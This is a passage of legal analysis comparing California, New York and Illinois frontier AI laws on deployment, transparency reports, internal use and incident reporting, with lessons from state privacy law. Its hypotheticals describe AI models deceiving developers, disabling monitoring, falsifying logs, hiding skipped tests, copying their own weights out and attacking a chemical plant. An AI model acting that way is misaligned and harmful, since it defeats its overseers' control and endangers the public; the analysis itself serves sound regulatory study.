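A covered developer's duties for a given model depend on whether it releases the model, how much the model differs from an earlier one, and whether its own staff use it.

| What the developer does | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers also |
|---|---|---|
| Deploys a new frontier model | Transparency report | Risk summaries in the report |
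| Deploys a substantially modified version | Transparency report | Risk summaries in the report |
| Deploys a smaller update | No new report | Framework still applies |
| Uses a frontier model only internally | No report | Framework applies, and regular risk summaries go to the state |

### Specialized models

All of these duties concern frontier models. To count as one, a model must first be a foundation model, which means it must meet all three conditions of being trained on broad data, general in its output and adaptable. A developer might therefore present a model as a specialized tool to avoid the duties. For example, a model trained only on protein sequences that predicts only protein structures does not meet the definition, however much compute went into it.

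A coding assistant is a harder case. Suppose a company trains a general model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and then fine-tunes it on software. The assistant learned from broad data and remains adaptable, but the company could argue that it designed the assistant for one kind of output. That argument is weak if the assistant also drafts letters and answers medical questions. Even if the argument succeeds, the company is still a frontier developer because it trained the general model. It would avoid only the assistant's transparency report, and that omission would matter most if the company never released the general model.

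### What counts as deployment

A developer deploys a model when it lets a third party use, change or copy the model, or build it into other software. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes California's trigger as making a model available to "a third party", so one outside customer is enough, even without a public launch. Access through a website counts as use, so the customer doesn't need the weights. The developer must publish its transparency report before or when that access begins.

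California and New York do not count access as deployment if it is given for the "primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model", according to the texts reproduced by AGORA and the New York State Senate. The Illinois General Assembly added "researching". In all three states, the work must be on the frontier model itself. Experts who test whether a model can help build a weapon are evaluating it, so their access is excluded. Giving a drug company access to design molecules is a deployment even in Illinois, because the company is researching drugs rather than the model. The extra word mainly helps academics who study how a model works internally, which California and New York might well count as evaluation anyway.

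None of the laws defines "third party". Contractors who use the model for the developer's own work are probably not third parties. A sister company probably is, because it is a separate legal person and the affiliate rule combines only the companies' revenue. A corporate group could argue that the model never left the group, but it could not argue this once the sister company's customers start using the model.

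### Limited previews

Developers often give selected partners a new model before its public launch. Suppose a developer gives 30 companies access on March 1 and everyone else on June 1. If the preview counts as a deployment, a transparency report published on June 1 is three months late. Whether it counts depends on the primary purpose of the access, regardless of whether the developer calls it a "beta" or a "research preview."

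| Who gets early access | Is it a deployment? |
|---|---|
| Specialists hired to look for dangerous abilities | No |
| Academics who study the model's inner workings | Not in Illinois, and probably not in California or New York |
| Partners who run agreed tests and return the results | Probably not |
| Banks that use the model to find flaws in their own software | Yes |
| Paying customers who occasionally send feedback | Almost certainly |

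Many previews mix testing with ordinary work. If the 30 companies send 2 million requests and only 100,000 belong to agreed tests, 95 percent of requests are ordinary work, which suggests that evaluation is not the primary purpose. The developer could reply that seeing how the model performs in real work is also evaluation. But every company learns something from its customers, so accepting that reply too readily would exempt almost any release. An assessor should check whether the partners pay, whether their contracts require test results, whether anyone at the developer reads those results, and whether access ends when the tests do.

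A developer can't keep a preview secret if it counts as a deployment, because the report must appear on the developer's website. The developer may redact trade secrets from the report but must generally describe what it removed and why.

When the developer opens the same model to everyone in June, it probably doesn't have to publish a second report, because the model is neither new nor modified. The March report may be out of date by then, since it described the intended uses and restrictions for 30 vetted companies. None of the laws expressly requires an update, but a state could argue that leaving an outdated description of the safeguards online misleads the public about catastrophic risk.

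### New models and substantial modifications

The laws don't define a "new" frontier model. A model trained from scratch is new on any ordinary reading, even if the developer numbers it as a minor version. If the developer continues training from existing weights, the question is usually whether the result is "substantially modified". The rule for adding up compute doesn't settle this, because it determines only whether the result is a frontier model.

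All three laws require a large developer's framework to explain how the developer decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report, so each large developer in effect writes its own test. Smaller frontier developers do not need a framework and have to apply the statute's wording directly.

Published safety policies differ in how they decide when a model needs fresh scrutiny. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) uses tests before deployment to estimate whether a model's risks have reached a new tier. For hacking, a Tier 2 model can, for example, automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Tier 3 model can, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also begins by identifying capability levels at which a model would pose severe risks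 without further safeguards.

Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy used a rule based partly on time. It called for a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, defined as a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that also accounts for better algorithms. It also called for one after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is organized around risk reports. It is voluntary, and Anthropic uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53.

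Anthropic's 2024 rule and OpenAI's tiers govern safety testing, but a developer could adopt either approach to decide when it must publish a transparency report, and the two can lead to different results. Suppose a developer releases a Tier 2 model in January, fine-tunes it for seven months and releases the result in August. The August version completes 55 percent of a set of hacking tasks, up from 40 percent, but still can't find unknown flaws in well-defended systems on its own. Under the six-month rule, it needs a fresh assessment and would get a new report, while a rule based only on tiers would treat it as a minor revision that doesn't need one.

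If a developer compares each update only with the one before it, ten updates that each add 3 percentage points may all count as minor, even though they add 30 points in total. Comparing each update with the last model that had a transparency report prevents this.

A developer's own rule may not settle which updates trigger the duty to publish. That duty applies to any "substantially modified version", and the statutes don't make the developer's judgment conclusive. An Attorney General could argue that an update was substantial even if it didn't count as substantial under the developer's framework. The developer's best answer is that the legislature told it to set out how it decides, so a court should respect a reasonable rule that the developer published in advance and followed. That answer fails if the rule is so lenient that no update would ever qualify.

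A large developer that broke its own rule would be in a worse position, because all three states penalize failure to follow the framework. The developer could then cite unclear wording as a defense. Fortune (2026) reported that when a watchdog group complained about the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI replied that it had complied and that its policy's language was ambiguous.

A developer can also change its rule shortly before a release. It has 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, so it could adopt a looser rule on March 1, release an update without a report on March 2, and publish the change on March 31. Until then, outsiders would judge the release by the old rule. An assessor should ask for the internal version of the framework that applied on the release date.

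A developer can make a model more dangerous without modifying it, for example by connecting it to tools that let it carry out long tasks, or by publishing its weights when it was previously available only through the developer's website. Because the model itself hasn't changed, the developer probably owes no new report. OpenAI acknowledges part of this problem in its framework, where it treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound because better supporting software may reveal abilities that the tests missed. A large developer could commit in its framework to issuing a new report after taking such steps, and the states could then enforce that commitment.

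### Models used only internally

A developer that never releases a model avoids the transparency report, but a large developer still has other duties. Its framework must also apply to unreleased frontier models, covering both the risks of internal use and the review of risk assessments before the developer uses a model "extensively internally". The statutes don't define "extensively". Using a model to write much of a company's code would surely qualify, but having a few researchers try one for a week probably would not.

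According to the introduction to OpenAI's framework, its risk process covers models the company has released. It covers internally used models only "in some cases", where the concern is a model getting around oversight. Taken alone, that wording is narrower than the statutory topic of internal-use risk, which includes other risks as well as models circumventing oversight. For instance, an employee could use an unreleased model to plan a cyberattack while the model did exactly as instructed. A regulator could reasonably ask which internal uses OpenAI assesses for such risks.

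Large developers must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This wording does not itself require an assessment. If a developer's framework provides for only one assessment a year, the developer could argue that it has nothing to send in the other three quarters. The summaries are confidential, so an outside assessor usually can't check them. New York's public records exemption cites the wrong section for these summaries, so someone requesting them could make a technical argument for disclosure.

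The developer can replace the three-month schedule with another reasonable one, but the states differ on who decides:

- **California** lets the developer specify the schedule and inform the Office of Emergency Services in writing. It does not require the office's agreement.
- **New York** lets the developer request a schedule, which its new office must agree to.
- **Illinois** lets the developer specify the schedule and communicate it in writing "with written updates, as appropriate and agreed upon by the Agency".

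The Illinois wording is ambiguous. Grammatically, "agreed upon" seems to describe only the updates, which would leave the schedule to the developer, as in California. The agency could respond that lawmakers had little reason to require agreement on updates but not on the schedule. A cautious developer would keep filing every three months until the agency agrees to a change.

Suppose a large developer tells all three states that it will file once a year. In California, the change takes effect if a yearly schedule is reasonable. That is doubtful for a company that replaces its internal models every few months, because it could start using a model and retire it before the state heard of it. In New York, the three-month schedule continues until the office agrees to the change. If the developer skips three summaries and each counts as a separate violation, the maximum penalty is $7 million.

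A frontier developer below the revenue threshold does not have to produce a framework or these summaries. If it keeps a powerful model for its own use, it has no regular duty to tell anyone that the model exists. It must still report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

### "Approaches" and "handles"

Illinois, like California, requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each framework topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. The different verb probably matters little, because a company that describes its approach to testing will normally describe what it does. The words "in detail" could matter more in court. New York's Attorney General can seek a penalty when a large developer fails to publish a "compliant document", so a framework with too little detail may itself be a violation.

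A framework's only rule on modifications might be, "We consider relevant test results when deciding whether an update is substantial." In California or Illinois, the developer could argue that this describes an approach, though barely. New York would have a good case that the rule lacks detail, because it omits which tests count, what result would make an update substantial and who decides. Judges are unlikely to go much further and decide how long a testing policy must be. New York's regulator could make the standard clearer, since it may consider additional publication requirements, according to MultiState.

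A developer that writes one framework for all three states has to meet New York's standard, which requires more detail than California's. If the developer promises to publish a new report whenever an update raises a model's score on a named hacking test by 10 percentage points, California can penalize the developer for breaking that promise, even though California would have accepted a vaguer one.

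## Reporting incidents under different deadlines and federal substitutes

A developer can't time a critical safety incident the way it can time a release around its transparency report. All three laws require every frontier developer to report these incidents, and they define them identically. But they set different deadlines and differ on how far a federal rule can replace the state's own.

### Four kinds of incident

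The texts published by AGORA, the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly list the same four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. **Theft or tampering.** Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. **Catastrophic harm.** A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. **Loss of control.** A frontier model gets out of control and causes death or bodily injury.
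4. **Deception.** A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count.

Developers must report theft or loss of control only once it has killed or injured someone. Deception is the only kind of incident they may have to report before any harm occurs. How a developer classifies an event therefore determines whether the state learns of it.

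| Event | Is a report due? |
|---|---|
| A thief copies a frontier model's weights, and no injury follows | No |
| The thief uses the copy in an attack that injures one person | Yes |
| A model escapes its developer's control and deletes a small firm's files | No |
| A model escapes control and does $1.2 billion of damage to property | Yes |
| A customer uses a model to plan a chemical attack that kills 20 people | Unsettled |
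| A model hides its actions from its developer during ordinary work | Only if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| A model does the same in a test designed to provoke it | No |
| A model deceives a customer but not its developer | No, unless catastrophic harm or a loss of control with injuries follows |

It is unclear whether the chemical attack must be reported, because the list of reportable incidents doesn't clearly cover misuse by an ordinary customer. Nobody stole the weights or lost control of the model, so the attack is reportable only as catastrophic harm. The developer could argue that 20 deaths are too few, because the law's threshold is more than 50 casualties. The state could answer that the risk was one of mass killing and that the definition covers any "harm" resulting from that risk. The developer's reading is not absurd, but the state's seems better, since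 a single injury is enough to make theft or loss of control reportable.

Developers have the most room for judgment when the incident involves deception. A coding model that edits a log to hide skipped tests is being deceptive, but this probably has little to do with mass casualties. If the model edits the log to hide that it copied its own weights to an outside server, the developer would struggle to call the added risk immaterial. Many real events will fall between these two, and the developer alone makes the first decision about them.

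New York's original law would have given developers less room to avoid reporting. It required a report of any incident that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Michael Borgia of Davis Wright Tremaine notes in the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* that this could cover even a tiny increase. He thinks the amended wording gives companies more certainty, but he also says that the words "foreseeable" and "material" let them disregard risks that they can plausibly call unforeseeable or immaterial.

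A developer that decides an event is not reportable doesn't have to record or explain the decision. An assessor should ask which events the company considered but didn't report, and who made those decisions. A large developer's framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents. If the framework lists evasion of monitoring as a warning sign, the company can't easily dismiss a case of it as immaterial. From 2028, the Illinois auditor can check whether the company followed its incident procedure.

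The laws don't require developers to report incidents involving models below the compute threshold. California and Illinois encourage developers to report them, while New York's law doesn't mention them.

### One incident under three laws

Suppose a large developer uses a frontier model to maintain its servers in all three states. On Monday, March 1, 2027, the model switches off part of the monitoring and falsifies the logs. An engineer notices a gap in the logs on Wednesday, March 3. By noon on Friday, March 5, the security team has evidence that the model used the gap to break into a chemical plant's control system. At noon on March 12, the company's safety committee formally concludes that this was a critical safety incident.

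| State | What starts the clock | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | Noon on March 8 |
| New York | Learning such facts, or determining that an incident has occurred | Noon on March 8, on the better reading |
| California | "Discovering" the incident | March 20, if the evidence of March 5 amounts to discovery |

In Illinois, the 72-hour deadline starts when the developer has the facts, regardless of the committee's decision. The developer must send the report to both the emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

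New York's rule joins its two starting points with "or", so a developer could argue that meeting either deadline is enough, which would give it until March 15. On that reading, the reference to reasonable belief would have almost no effect, because a company could always wait until it determined that an incident had occurred. The rule makes more sense if the clock starts at whichever point comes first. The Department of Financial Services, which will house New York's new office, already makes banks and insurers report cyberattacks within 72 hours, but that clock starts only when the company determines that an incident has occurred. The AI law adds reasonable belief, which suggests that lawmakers wanted to keep companies from delaying a report by putting off that determination.

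California's law is the most lenient because it doesn't define "discovering". Fifteen days from the gap in the logs would end on March 18, and 15 days from the company committee's decision would end on March 27. The later date would be hard to defend, since the company discovered what had happened on March 5 and spent the following week deciding how to classify it. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes the deadline as 15 days from the incident itself, which would be March 16. The enacted text doesn't support that reading, which would make a developer late if it took three weeks to find an incident.

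A developer can't delay any of these deadlines merely by keeping the evidence from its executives, because the law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in their jobs. But it can avoid learning the facts, since the reporting rules don't require it to look for incidents, and a company that keeps few logs will rarely catch a model deceiving it. To judge whether a report was late, an assessor should compare the time of the first alert with the times when investigators recorded their findings, and give little weight to the date of the formal decision.

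**Imminent danger.** Now suppose that at 10 a.m. on Saturday, March 6, the team finds that the model changed a pressure setting and that the plant could explode when it restarts. When a developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require it to disclose the incident within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. The team's deadline is 10 a.m. on Sunday.

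Davis Polk describes this as a reduction of the 72-hour deadline to 24 hours. The text is less clear, because the two rules can require reports to different recipients. A developer that calls the police may still have to report to the state offices, so the safe course is to do both. The clause also ends with "as required by law", which a developer could read to mean that it must warn someone only when another law already requires it. But under that reading, the clause would add no new duty.

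A more serious gap is that the 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and a loss of control doesn't count as one until it has caused an injury. If the model had broken into the plant without deceiving its developer, these laws would not have required a warning before somebody got hurt. Other laws might require one, and most companies would surely give one anyway.

### Why 72 hours will usually govern

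A developer whose model operates in all three states must have a report ready within 72 hours, so California's longer deadline rarely helps it. Bradford Newman of Eversheds Sutherland, another lawyer the Cybersecurity Law Report interviewed, expects the large developers to build everything around "the most rigorous regulatory scheme" unless they pull out of a state. Waiting another 12 days to report to California would gain a developer little, because New York's office may share the report with other governments in the meantime.

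Marian Waldmann Agarwal of Morrison Foerster predicts in the same article that companies may find 72 hours difficult, given the chaos that usually follows when something goes wrong, but the report can be short. The states ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer can file a page of preliminary facts and amend it later. It may also leave the first report as it is, because none of the three laws expressly requires an amendment when the facts turn out to be worse than first reported.

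The differences could still benefit a developer that keeps a model in-house. If only staff in California use an unreleased model, and it runs on no servers in New York or Illinois, the territorial limits of those two states' laws may leave California's 15-day deadline as the only one. A developer may also first encounter deception in an unreleased model.

The different triggers also matter when an alarm proves false. Suppose the security team finds on March 10 that a software fault, not the model, altered the logs and contacted the plant. The developer has already had to report to New York and Illinois, because on March 5 it reasonably believed that an incident had occurred. It does not have to report to California, because there was no incident to discover. An assessor who finds reports in New York and Illinois but not in California should check how the investigation ended before treating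 the missing report as a breach.

Only someone with access to the company's files could make that comparison. All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymized totals. California's first summary is due from January 2027, New York's from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029.

It is unclear how strictly New York will apply its 72-hour rule. Borgia calls the Department of Financial Services "one of the most ambitious and aggressive technology regulators in the country". Vivek Mohan of Gibson Dunn expects the department to enforce the filing and fee requirements vigorously, but is unsure how it will handle standards as open-ended as the definition of a reportable incident.

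### Complying through a federal standard

Each law lets a developer meet a designated federal standard instead of a state duty. The standard can be a law, a regulation or a guidance document, and it doesn't have to require reports to the state. The developer must first declare that it intends to use the standard. If it then fails to meet the standard, it violates the state law, so even voluntary federal guidance becomes binding on a developer that has opted in.

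California and New York limit the federal substitute to incident reporting. A developer that used one would still have to produce the framework, transparency reports and summaries of internal risk that both states require. The main difference is that New York requires the developer to send the state's office a copy of every federal incident report when it sends the original. California has no such requirement, so its Office of Emergency Services might learn of an incident only if federal officials passed the report on.

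The Illinois clause is much broader, because a developer that meets a designated federal standard counts as complying with the whole act. Its conditions are also stricter. The standard must address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the act, and must require independent audits of large developers' risk assessments and incident reporting that are at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's own.

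| What the federal standard requires | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports within 10 days | Could qualify | Probably not | Probably not |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | Could qualify | Could qualify | No, because it lacks audits |
| Reports within 72 hours and equivalent audits | Could qualify | Could qualify | Could qualify, if it also treats risk equivalently |

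The Illinois clause could excuse developers from state duties that the federal standard doesn't cover. None of its conditions requires the federal standard to include whistleblower protections or developer registration. Read literally, the clause would deem a developer that fully met a designated standard compliant with those parts of the act too, even if the standard never mentioned them. The state could reply that the clause deems a developer compliant only "to the extent" that it meets the standard, but that phrase refers to how fully the developer meets the federal standard, not how much of the act the standard covers. The agency can reduce this risk by specifying in the designation which duties the standard replaces.

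Illinois law is also less clear about how a substitute ends. In California and New York, the state must revoke a designation that no longer meets the conditions, and the developer's protection ends with it. Under the Illinois text, protection lasts until the developer withdraws its declaration, and the agency need only issue "updated guidance documents" if the conditions are no longer met. If a later administration weakened the federal standard, a developer could claim that it remained protected for as long as it liked. The better reading is that a standard is no longer designated once the agency removes it from its list.

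There is no public sign that any of the three states had designated a federal standard by early December 2026. California's reporting page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, lists none, and Davis Polk wrote in 2026 that no qualifying federal incident-reporting standard existed. Designation is optional in California and New York. Illinois's agency "shall" designate one or more standards, but it can't do so until a qualifying one exists, and the act sets no deadline.

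### Whether the White House Accord could qualify

The closest candidate for a federal substitute is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). President Trump signed it on September 29, 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes four layers: controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

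The companies have since agreed on dates, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

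As it stands, the Accord probably can't qualify as a federal substitute in any of the three states, because every state's clause requires a duty to report incidents and none of the Accord's commitments is one. It is also doubtful that a voluntary agreement between the president and six companies is a "law, regulation, or guidance document". A company could write a 72-hour reporting rule into its January standards, but those would be internal standards, not federal ones.

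The audits also fall short of Illinois's conditions. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, whereas Illinois requires an audit every year. In *Schellman CEO*, a commentary on the Accord, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI assessments, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question matters in Illinois, which has strict rules on auditors' independence. A company could still use the same auditor for both audits if the auditor met the Illinois rules.

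A federal agency could turn the Accord into a plausible substitute by publishing guidance that added 72-hour incident reporting and detailed audit rules. If Illinois then designated that guidance, a company that opted in would break state law by missing commitments that are now only "morally binding."

Congress could also set a standard. The draft House bill that Law360 reported in June 2026 would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), it would also require audits of the leading developers twice a year, more often than Illinois requires them. But the bill would override state laws for three years, and developers might not need a substitute during that time. The bill would be more useful to Illinois if Congress kept the audits and dropped the override.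 House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release.

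## What state privacy law shows about avoidance

Unless Congress overrides the state AI laws, developers will face several of them at once, just as companies that handle personal data have faced multiple state privacy laws for years. California's Consumer Privacy Act took effect in 2020, and *Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026) counts twenty-two other states that have passed privacy laws since 2019. These laws define the businesses they cover in very different ways, so they offer evidence of what companies do when definitions differ.

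### One company under three thresholds

California's act covers a for-profit business that operates in the state, handles residents' data and meets any one of three tests, which LegiScan's *CA SB435* reproduces. One test is a revenue threshold, originally $25 million. Baker Donelson's *Consumer Data Privacy Law Guide California* gives the current threshold as $26.6 million in worldwide revenue. Virginia has no test based on revenue alone. Texas exempts most small businesses, using federal size limits that vary by industry.

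Suppose a company sells a fitness app and earns $30 million a year. It has 60,000 users in California, 40,000 in Virginia and 150,000 in Texas, and it doesn't sell their data or share it for advertising.

| | California | Virginia | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | More than about $26.6 million | No test | Above the federal small-business limit, where the industry's limit is based on revenue |
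| Number of residents | 100,000 whose data the company buys, sells or shares | 100,000 whose data it handles, or 25,000 if it also meets the test below | No minimum |
| Revenue from selling data | At least half | More than half | No test |
| The fitness company | Covered | Not covered | Mostly exempt |

The company is covered only in California, although most of its users live in Texas. When Texas passed its law in 2023, the federal small-business limit for software publishers was $47 million in average annual revenue, so the company counts as small there. It would still need users' consent before selling sensitive data, such as health information.

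How a company can avoid a law depends on what the law's threshold measures. A business with 105,000 users in Virginia could fall below the state privacy law's threshold the following year by deleting 10,000 dormant accounts. It would avoid the law, but it would also hold less personal data, which is one aim of privacy law. Delaying sales to stay under the AI laws' $500 million revenue threshold, by contrast, wouldn't make any model safer.

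California's privacy act is also more lenient toward corporate groups than the AI laws are. It extends coverage to a parent or subsidiary only if the two companies share a brand and the covered business shares consumers' data with the other. The AI laws' affiliate rule has neither condition. Under the privacy act, a group could therefore keep a small subsidiary outside coverage by giving it a separate name and keeping its data separate.

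The privacy act defines "control", which the AI laws leave undefined. Under the act, control means holding more than half of the votes, controlling the election of most directors, or having the power to exercise a controlling influence over management. A California court could look to that definition when interpreting SB 53 but would not have to follow it.

### Companies missing from a register

Data brokers collect and sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. California, Texas, Oregon and Vermont require them to register. In April 2025, two advocacy groups, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, copied the four states' registers, plus an older California one, and looked for companies that appeared in some but not others. They describe their method in *Analysis Report of Data Broker Registration Gaps* (2025), a letter to California's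 regulators. They used a program to match entries by business name, email domain and web domain, then checked the resulting list by hand. They found 750 distinct brokers.

| State | On the register | Missing, out of 750 |
|---|---|---|
| California | 459 | 291 |
| Vermont | 441 | 309 |
| Oregon | 275 | 475 |
| Texas | 226 | 524 |

The last column is 750 minus the number of companies on each register, so it treats every company that had ever registered anywhere as one that might belong in all four states. Many of the 291 companies counted as missing in California appear only in California's older register, so they are not examples of companies choosing one state over another.

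The two groups did not claim that any of these companies had broken the law. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Why Are Hundreds of Data Brokers not Registering with States?* (2025) gives two innocent explanations. A broker that handles only Texans' data does not have to register in California, and one that registered in Vermont in 2020 may have since left the business.

The laws also differ in whom they cover. Suppose a broker earns $10 million a year, a fifth of it from selling data on 60,000 Texans and 30,000 Californians. It exceeds Texas's threshold of 50,000 residents but meets none of California's three tests. Vermont, unlike the other three states, does not exempt companies that federal credit-reporting law covers. This probably explains why several mortgage-credit and tenant-screening firms on the list were registered only in Vermont.

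Timing and errors account for some of the gap too. California's register had grown from 459 to 522 companies by the time the groups published their findings in June. The Electronic Frontier Foundation later said that one company it had listed as missing from Vermont's register had registered there in January.

Some of the gaps turned out to be violations. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) has since acted against at least three companies on the list: Cybba, SalesIntel and S&P Global, according to its *Board decisions*. Cybba, a Boston advertising company, agreed to pay $52,400 for missing the 2025 deadline (CalPrivacy (2026)). It was the fourteenth broker the agency had penalized for not registering, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California's DROP Era Enforcement Begins* (2026). The comparison was therefore useful for finding companies to investigate, but three cases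 out of 291 are weak evidence of how many of the others broke the law.

Even a violation does not show that a company was trying to avoid the law. JD Supra's *CalPrivacy's Latest Data Broker Crackdown* reports that S&P Global, a large financial data company, intended to register as a data broker and believed it had. The company was unregistered for 313 days before the agency contacted it, and it paid $62,600, or $200 a day. A lawyer quoted in AdExchanger's *Pay Attention To The Delete Act* says many companies don't realize the definition may include them.

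Datamasters is a better example of a company denying that the law applied. When investigators first contacted it, the company said it did no business in California. PPC Land's *California data broker fined $45,000 for selling health condition lists* reports that the agency then produced a spreadsheet from the company's website that identified California student records. Datamasters retracted its claims, and the agency ordered it to stop selling Californians' data, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *CalPrivacy Escalates Data Broker Enforcement into Health Data*.

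The comparison would also have missed any brokers that had never registered anywhere. And being on the register does not show that a company obeys the rest of the law. Gueorguieva and colleagues reviewed the privacy policies of all 522 brokers on California's register and found that only 9 percent published every figure the law required. They then tested how 250 of them handled privacy requests and found that 43 percent made it impossible for people to exercise all of their rights. They attribute the failures partly to a system that leaves brokers to make their own compliance decisions.

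### Disputes over what counts as a sale

A business can also accept that a privacy law covers it but deny that a particular activity triggers a duty. California's act gives people the right to stop a business from selling their personal information, and it defines a sale as an exchange for "monetary or other valuable consideration". Retailers commonly let advertising and analytics companies place trackers on their websites. These companies don't pay money for the data, so a retailer could argue that it isn't selling the data.

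The state's Attorney General rejected that argument in a case against the cosmetics retailer Sephora. The complaint alleged that Sephora gave other companies access to customers' data in return for advertising benefits and free or discounted analytics, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *California Attorney General Settles First Ever CCPA Enforcement Action* (2022). The Attorney General treated these benefits as payment for the data. Hunton's *First CCPA Enforcement Action Settlement Announced by California AG* (2022) reports that the case came out of a review of more than 100 online retailers. Sephora did not fix the problem within the 30 days it had after the state notified it, and agreed to pay $1.2 million.

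Sephora had some grounds for its position. Inside Privacy's *California Attorney General Announces First CCPA Settlement* notes that the meaning of "sale" was disputed and that the Attorney General had earlier declined to say whether it covered various advertising practices. Sephora settled, so no court decided the question. By then, California's voters had approved a change, in force from 2023, that gives people the same right over data "shared" for targeted advertising, with or without payment. This left little reason to argue over the meaning of "sale".

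Sephora could also have lawfully kept the transfers from counting as sales. Contracts limiting the recipients to working on Sephora's behalf would have made them "service providers". According to the complaint, Sephora did not have such contracts with all of them. Signing and following these contracts changes what happens to the data, unlike merely rewording a privacy policy.

ROR Partners, a Las Vegas marketing firm that works for gyms and wellness brands, used a database of more than 262 million American adults to build "custom audiences" for its clients. It had not registered as a data broker. In *In the Matter of ROR Partners, LLC* (2025), CalPrivacy held that providing these audiences was a sale of personal information, even though the firm bundled them with advertising services: "A sale is a sale." The firm admitted the facts and agreed to pay $50,000, plus the registration fee it had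 missed. Much of the agency's evidence came from the firm's own advertising, which promoted its data as a reason to hire it.

Similar practices have continued despite these cases. In November 2026, FedEx agreed to pay nearly $3 million over claims that it shared website visitors' data with advertisers without telling the visitors or letting them refuse, according to Law360's *FedEx Hit With $3M Calif. Privacy Fine Over Ad Tracking*. A month earlier, Lyft settled for $1.8 million because its app offered no way to opt out of the sale of personal information (California Attorney General's *Privacy Rights Can’t Be Left in the Rearview* (2026)).

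California's privacy act also requires a court or the agency to disregard the intermediate steps when a company splits one transaction into several steps to avoid the act. Cooley's *Title 1.81.5. California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* lists this rule as "Noncircumvention of Sale Restrictions". The three AI laws have no comparable general rule, although the "acting in concert" wording in the New York and Illinois laws could prevent some of the same avoidance.

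Texas closed a different gap by changing its definition of a data broker. Its law originally covered only companies whose principal source of revenue was brokering data, so a large company that sold a great deal of data was exempt if it earned more from something else. Lawmakers removed that condition effective September 1, 2025, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Expands and Modifies Data Broker Registration Law*, but Privacy World's *Texas Legislature Amends Data Broker Law to Broaden Definition* (2025) notes that the amendment arguably narrowed the law's thresholds.

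### Exempting an institution or its data

Most state privacy laws include an exemption for finance, because a federal law, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, already regulates how financial institutions handle customers' data. Virginia and Texas exempt the institutions themselves, while California exempts only the data that the federal law covers.

Suppose a bank collects income details from loan applicants and also tracks people who browse its website but never become customers. The federal law covers the applicants' details, so all three states exempt that data. It generally does not cover the browsing records of people who never seek a financial product, so California's act applies to those records. In Virginia and Texas, the bank has no duties under the state privacy law for either kind of data.

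An exemption for financial institutions can cover more than banks, because the federal definition also includes many mortgage brokers, tax preparers and car dealers that arrange loans. Such a dealer in Texas could argue that the state's privacy law does not apply even to its marketing lists. Connecticut began with a similar exemption, but its legislature voted in 2025 to exempt the data rather than the institution, while keeping exemptions for banks, insurers and some other institutions.

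New York's AI law has both types of exemption: its university exemption depends on the project, while its Empire AI exemption depends only on who the developer is. An exemption for an institution is easier to apply, but it gives companies more reason to place an activity inside the exempt institution.

### Products withheld from Illinois and Texas

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before they collect face scans, fingerprints or similar data. People can sue for $1,000 for a careless violation and $5,000 for a deliberate or reckless one. Texas has a related law that only its Attorney General can enforce, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

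Several companies have kept products or features out of these states:

- **Google** did not offer a 2018 feature that matched users' selfies with faces in paintings to people in Illinois and Texas.
- **Sony** refused to sell its Aibo robot dog, which can recognize faces, to residents of Illinois.
- **Meta** turned off some face filters and avatars on Facebook and Instagram in both states in May 2022. It denied that they used facial recognition and said it wanted to avoid meritless lawsuits.
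- **Amazon's Ring** did not offer a face-recognition feature for its doorbells in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon, when it introduced the feature elsewhere in the United States in December 2025.

These cases show that companies do withhold products because of a state law, even in a state as large as Texas. But apart from Sony, they withheld a single feature and kept selling everything else. Meta lost very little because its users in Illinois could still use Instagram. Continuing to offer the filters could have been expensive. Facebook had agreed to pay $650 million to settle an Illinois lawsuit over face recognition in photos, and Texas had sued Meta three months before Meta removed the filters.

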